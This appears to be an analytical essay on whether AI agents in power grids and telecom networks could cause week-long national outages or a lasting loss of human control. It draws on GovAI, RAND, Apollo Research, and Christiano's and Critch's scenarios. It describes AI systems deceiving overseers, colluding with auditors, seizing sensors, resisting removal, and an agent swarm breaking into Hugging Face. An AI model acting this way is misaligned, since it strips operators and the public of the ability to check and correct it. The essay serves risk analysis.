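Engineers can usually end an outage within a day or so, whatever caused it. Warnings of a catastrophe concern either an outage across much of a country that lasts a week or more, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Each requires conditions that a regional outage does not.

| Scale | Rough size | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | Millions of people, for hours or a day | A harmful action gets past the protections and spreads through one network |
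| Long national outage | Around 100 million people, for a week | Many networks fail together, and something prevents engineers from restoring them |
| Lasting loss of human control | Permanent, or nearly so | AI systems keep acting against people's efforts to stop them, and people can't cut off the computers and power they run on |

A long power outage would not by itself cause people to lose control of AI systems, since the agents would stop too once their backup power ran out. People could also lose control without an outage.

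*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, similarly sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. A long blackout caused by an agent would probably be bounded.

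They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause such an event as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat, but this gives little indication of when. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would take almost 700 years to reach 50 per cent.

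### How large is a $100 billion blackout?

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (van der Merwe, 2026), the AI governance research organization GovAI estimated that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $143 each, and roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

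Accidents have come much closer to GovAI's scenario than attacks have. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected about 50 million people. If they were without power for a day on average, that was 50 million person-days, or a fourteenth of the scenario's total. GovAI's scenario affects twice as many people for seven times as long, so most of the remaining gap is in duration. The factor of 10,000 therefore reflects how little attackers have achieved so far, and grids are closer to a failure of this size than it suggests.

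Other estimates of the damage are higher. An earlier study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge considered a hypothetical attack that left 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C., without power. It estimated losses of up to $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a cyberattack could cut power in large parts of the United States, for days in most places and up to several weeks in others.

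GovAI examined two ways to cause the blackout in its scenario: physically damaging critical equipment, or setting off a cascade and then preventing recovery. It found no single technical bottleneck in either. The hardest part would be coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, which would require many different skills. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside wartime. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions specific to it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier, and that amount may be a better threshold.

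The damage estimate applies equally to accidents, since food in a freezer thaws at the same rate whatever caused the blackout. An accident would also have to keep the power off for a week to do that much damage. A cascade alone is unlikely to keep it off that long, because engineers start restoring the grid as soon as the cascade stops.

The coordination problem applies mostly to attackers, who have to break into each target. Utilities would install an agent themselves, and a bad update to it could reach hundreds of utilities on the same day. The earlier calculation for 20 utilities covered this kind of common-cause failure. Fear of retaliation also restrains governments from attacking, but it does not prevent software defects.

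Attackers can choose the substations whose loss would do the most damage and strike again during repairs. A faulty agent, by contrast, damages whatever its fault happens to affect, and engineers can disconnect it and keep it disconnected. A misaligned agent that kept finding ways around the engineers would be more like an attacker, and could make a blackout last much longer than a malfunction would.

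Power and communications outages could also make each other harder to repair. Crews repairing a power grid need phones and data links, while mobile base stations need power and often have batteries for only a few hours. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, adds that failures involving AI may spread through links that maps of physical connections don't show, such as a shared model or supplier.

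In the review's example, an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. An outdated manual could start the same chain without an attacker. The review describes how such failures could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

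### A model of AI spreading through a grid

An agent that works well at one utility may have different effects when most utilities use agents. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, explores this with a mathematical game. Some players generate power and want to keep their costs down. Others buy it for groups of customers and earn more by supplying more. All pay a penalty when supply and demand don't match. The paper measures the system's performance by a single number that combines the players' benefits and costs with the penalty.

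In each step, one randomly chosen player may change how much it generates or consumes, unless a communication failure has cut it off. It usually picks a good action but sometimes a bad one. The probability of choosing action *a* is

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the player's payoff, the sum covers every available action *b*, and a higher *T* means fewer bad choices. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 3, a player picks the worse one about 5 per cent of the time if *T* is 1, and about once in 8,000 times if *T* is 3.

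Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four AI abilities:

- They could consider every possible action, while players without AI considered only actions close to their current one.
- They got to act more often.
- They were half as likely to lose communication.
- They were more likely to pick the best action.

They varied the number of players with AI, from one of each type to twelve, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

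Only the ability to consider every action caused trouble. A few players with this ability helped the system reach its best state quickly and stay there. With more of them, the system improved faster at first, but more runs then drifted to a much worse state and tended to stay there. This happened because players who could choose any action occasionally made very large mistakes, which the next players often couldn't correct. Players limited to small changes made small mistakes, so they steadied the system.

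When the researchers limited the AI players to small changes too, the drift stopped, but the restricted system performed worse than one with a few unrestricted AI players.

The result is a reason to limit the size of changes, but it is weak evidence about real agents. Tapia and colleagues assumed the difference between the players, and a person with the same freedom would have caused the same trouble in the model. They also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they had adapted, and their version sometimes fell into the bad state even without AI. The game has no overloaded lines or cascades, so the bad state represents an inefficient grid rather than a blackout. The most useful finding is that a trial with a few agents can produce excellent results without showing how the system will behave with many.

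### Christiano's two stories

The best-known account of how automation failures could end in a lasting loss of control is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It begins with companies and governments using AI to improve measurable proxies for what people want, such as reported crime. These measures gradually stop reflecting what people want. For a while people notice this and correct the measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for them to do so.

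Christiano also describes systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to be useful and look harmless while people can still replace it. In training, it scores as well as a system that wants what its developers want, so training may not distinguish the two. He considers it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

These systems would stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". He expects this to happen during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. Some automated systems would fail in response to the shock, creating more unusual conditions that cause others to fail. Frightened people would make further mistakes. The collapse could look much like an ordinary cascade of failures, but afterwards powerful systems would still be seeking influence and people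 would probably be unable to remove them.

Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes how things could go wrong without any AI system secretly seeking power. AI runs factories, investment and defence, and people can judge it only by results. Early failures are easy to fix. When an AI adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent fund, developers start counting fraud discovered later as a heavy loss. When a factory's AI colludes with its auditors, people audit the auditors and add cameras and other sensors.

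Each repair works, but together the repairs train the AI agents to make sure nobody reports a problem. People grow used to warnings they can't check. Eventually, the agents take over the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, while every report shows no problems.

A telecom company might start down the same path after its agent cuts off service to a valley without the company noticing. The company starts judging the agent by customer complaints as well as by reports from phones. The agent then has a reason to restore service, as long as doing so is easier than blocking the complaints. For today's agents, restoring service would nearly always be easier, and an engineer could still drive to the valley with a phone to check. The situation Christiano describes becomes dangerous only when people no longer have an independent way to check what is happening.

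He did not present the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He thought a likely alternative was that fraud, theft and confusion would come much earlier. He also thought the danger would be significantly smaller if change were slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. Most agents in power grids and industrial plants still only advise, which is far from what either story describes.

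### Does every system have to be misaligned?

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a similar outcome with a different cause. In his story, automated companies trade mostly with one another, and the whole network comes to maximize production. People eventually realize that it no longer serves them, but they depend on it too much to stop it. Each company's AI chief executive may follow its board's instructions closely. The boards tell their AI executives to stop checking in with them because checking in is slow and their competitors no longer do it.

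Two telecom companies could face such a choice. Suppose each company spends 20 million euros a year having engineers approve agents' changes. A company that drops approval saves that money, but outages then cost it an average of 50 million euros a year. If it drops approval alone, it also wins 40 million euros of business from the other. The table shows each company's annual gain or loss compared with both keeping approval.

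| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −40 million, B: +10 million |
| **A drops approval** | A: +10 million, B: −40 million | A: −30 million, B: −30 million |

Company A is 10 million euros better off dropping approval whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and lose 30 million euros each, even if both companies' agents do exactly what their owners ask.

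Christiano objected that this doesn't explain how people would lose the benefits of the whole economy. An aligned company would also automate and compete, but it would still use its profits as its shareholders wished. Its AI could warn the board about where competition was leading. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would try to secure them for people. He suspected that the systems in Critch's story were misaligned, and thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little in the long run.

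Critch replied that the cost could be much higher during a short, intense race, and that alignment is a matter of degree. Agents that are highly aligned in each decision can still make many bad ones. If a telecom company's agents make 4,000 changes a day and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance of a week without an unacceptable change is only about 6 per cent (0.9999^28,000).

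Critch argues convincingly that shared defects, conflicts between agents and competition could cause a very large outage even if no agent pursues a goal its owner rejects. Christiano has the better argument about a lasting loss of control, because agents that follow instructions will also follow an instruction to stop. His argument would fail if a society depended on its agents so heavily that it couldn't survive stopping them.

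Critch's remedy is a binding agreement among competitors, and power grids already have one in the N-1 rule. Any utility could save money by ignoring it, but mandatory standards stop all of them from doing so. Telecom operators have no comparable rule about how much freedom they give their agents.

### Two forecasts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He argued that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He put the potential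 damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than in GovAI's scenario.

Several critics blame poor security for the incident behind the warning. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, 2026) that the agents did what they had been trained to do in an extremely lax test environment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the incident to negligence. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, though his explanation reflects poorly on the company.

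Others doubt that a takeover is feasible. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify says it would be expensive and nearly impossible. The article also notes that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, pointed out that AI agents need a model and a lot of computing, unlike ordinary botnets, which cost little to run. A company that provides the model can cut the agents off. John Thickstun of Cornell University said in Gulf News that the most capable models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them.

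The computing argument is strong against agents that copy themselves around the world, but weaker against agents that stay on their developer's computers and attack from there, as they did in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have stopped those agents at any time once it discovered that they were its own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggested that agents could also rent computing elsewhere, in which case the developer couldn't switch them off.

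A swarm could also do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to have a global effect. The period Amodei gave runs from March to September 2027, so the lack of a takeover by December 2026 doesn't refute him. But he gave few details of how it would happen, and going from 41 servers at one company to the whole internet is a very large step.

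Gartner forecasts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, a much smaller event than the one Amodei describes. CybersecAsia objects that the forecast appeared in a press release that didn't fully explain the method, and that suppliers can easily amplify such predictions in their marketing. It also argues that infrastructure failures rarely come from AI errors alone. Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells tools for managing access, blames automated accounts with too many permissions.

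These objections weaken the forecast as evidence but don't make the event unlikely. In November 2026, a technician installed a bad configuration that halted flights across the United States. If an agent had installed it the same way, Gartner could reasonably have claimed that its forecast had come true, though the forecast doesn't define how large a shutdown has to be or how much of it AI must have caused.

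### Would small failures lead to repairs?

Both of Christiano's stories assume that people fix the early failures. Infrastructure operators and regulators have a mixed record of doing this. Amazon made peer review mandatory after Kiro's outage, and Spain's regulator approved new voltage rules only after the blackout. Router upgrades disrupted US air traffic twice, 17 years apart. Organizations tend to fix the particular fault, and they do it faster when the damage is large and the cause is clear.

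When an agent's objective causes a failure, the cause may not be obvious. If an agent put a base station to sleep on a busy night, the company could wake the station, add it to a list of protected sites and close the case. That would restore service but leave the objective unchanged. Engineers would be more likely to question the objective if someone compared cases and found the same pattern at many stations.

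Amodei warned that people could easily dismiss the Hugging Face incident because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, or treat it as one company's failure. That didn't entirely happen, since Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. But few infrastructure failures would leave as much evidence as that incident did.

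People can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for ordinary faults. After the November outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Investigators and companies reported ordinary technical faults, including a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Stix and colleagues worry that such false alarms could make people sceptical of real ones.

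Power grid operators would probably respond best to a real warning, since engineers investigate large blackouts in detail and regulators can change binding standards. Telecom operators are more likely to dismiss a small agent failure as an ordinary outage, because their networks have many brief faults and no published standard calls for checking whether an agent's objective caused them.

Christiano pointed out that if people deal well with small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings. The remaining faults would be those that small failures don't reveal, such as a defect that every utility shares but that appears only in an extreme heat wave. An operator could test for some of these faults without waiting for an outage, by simulating the loss of all its agents at once during such a heat wave.
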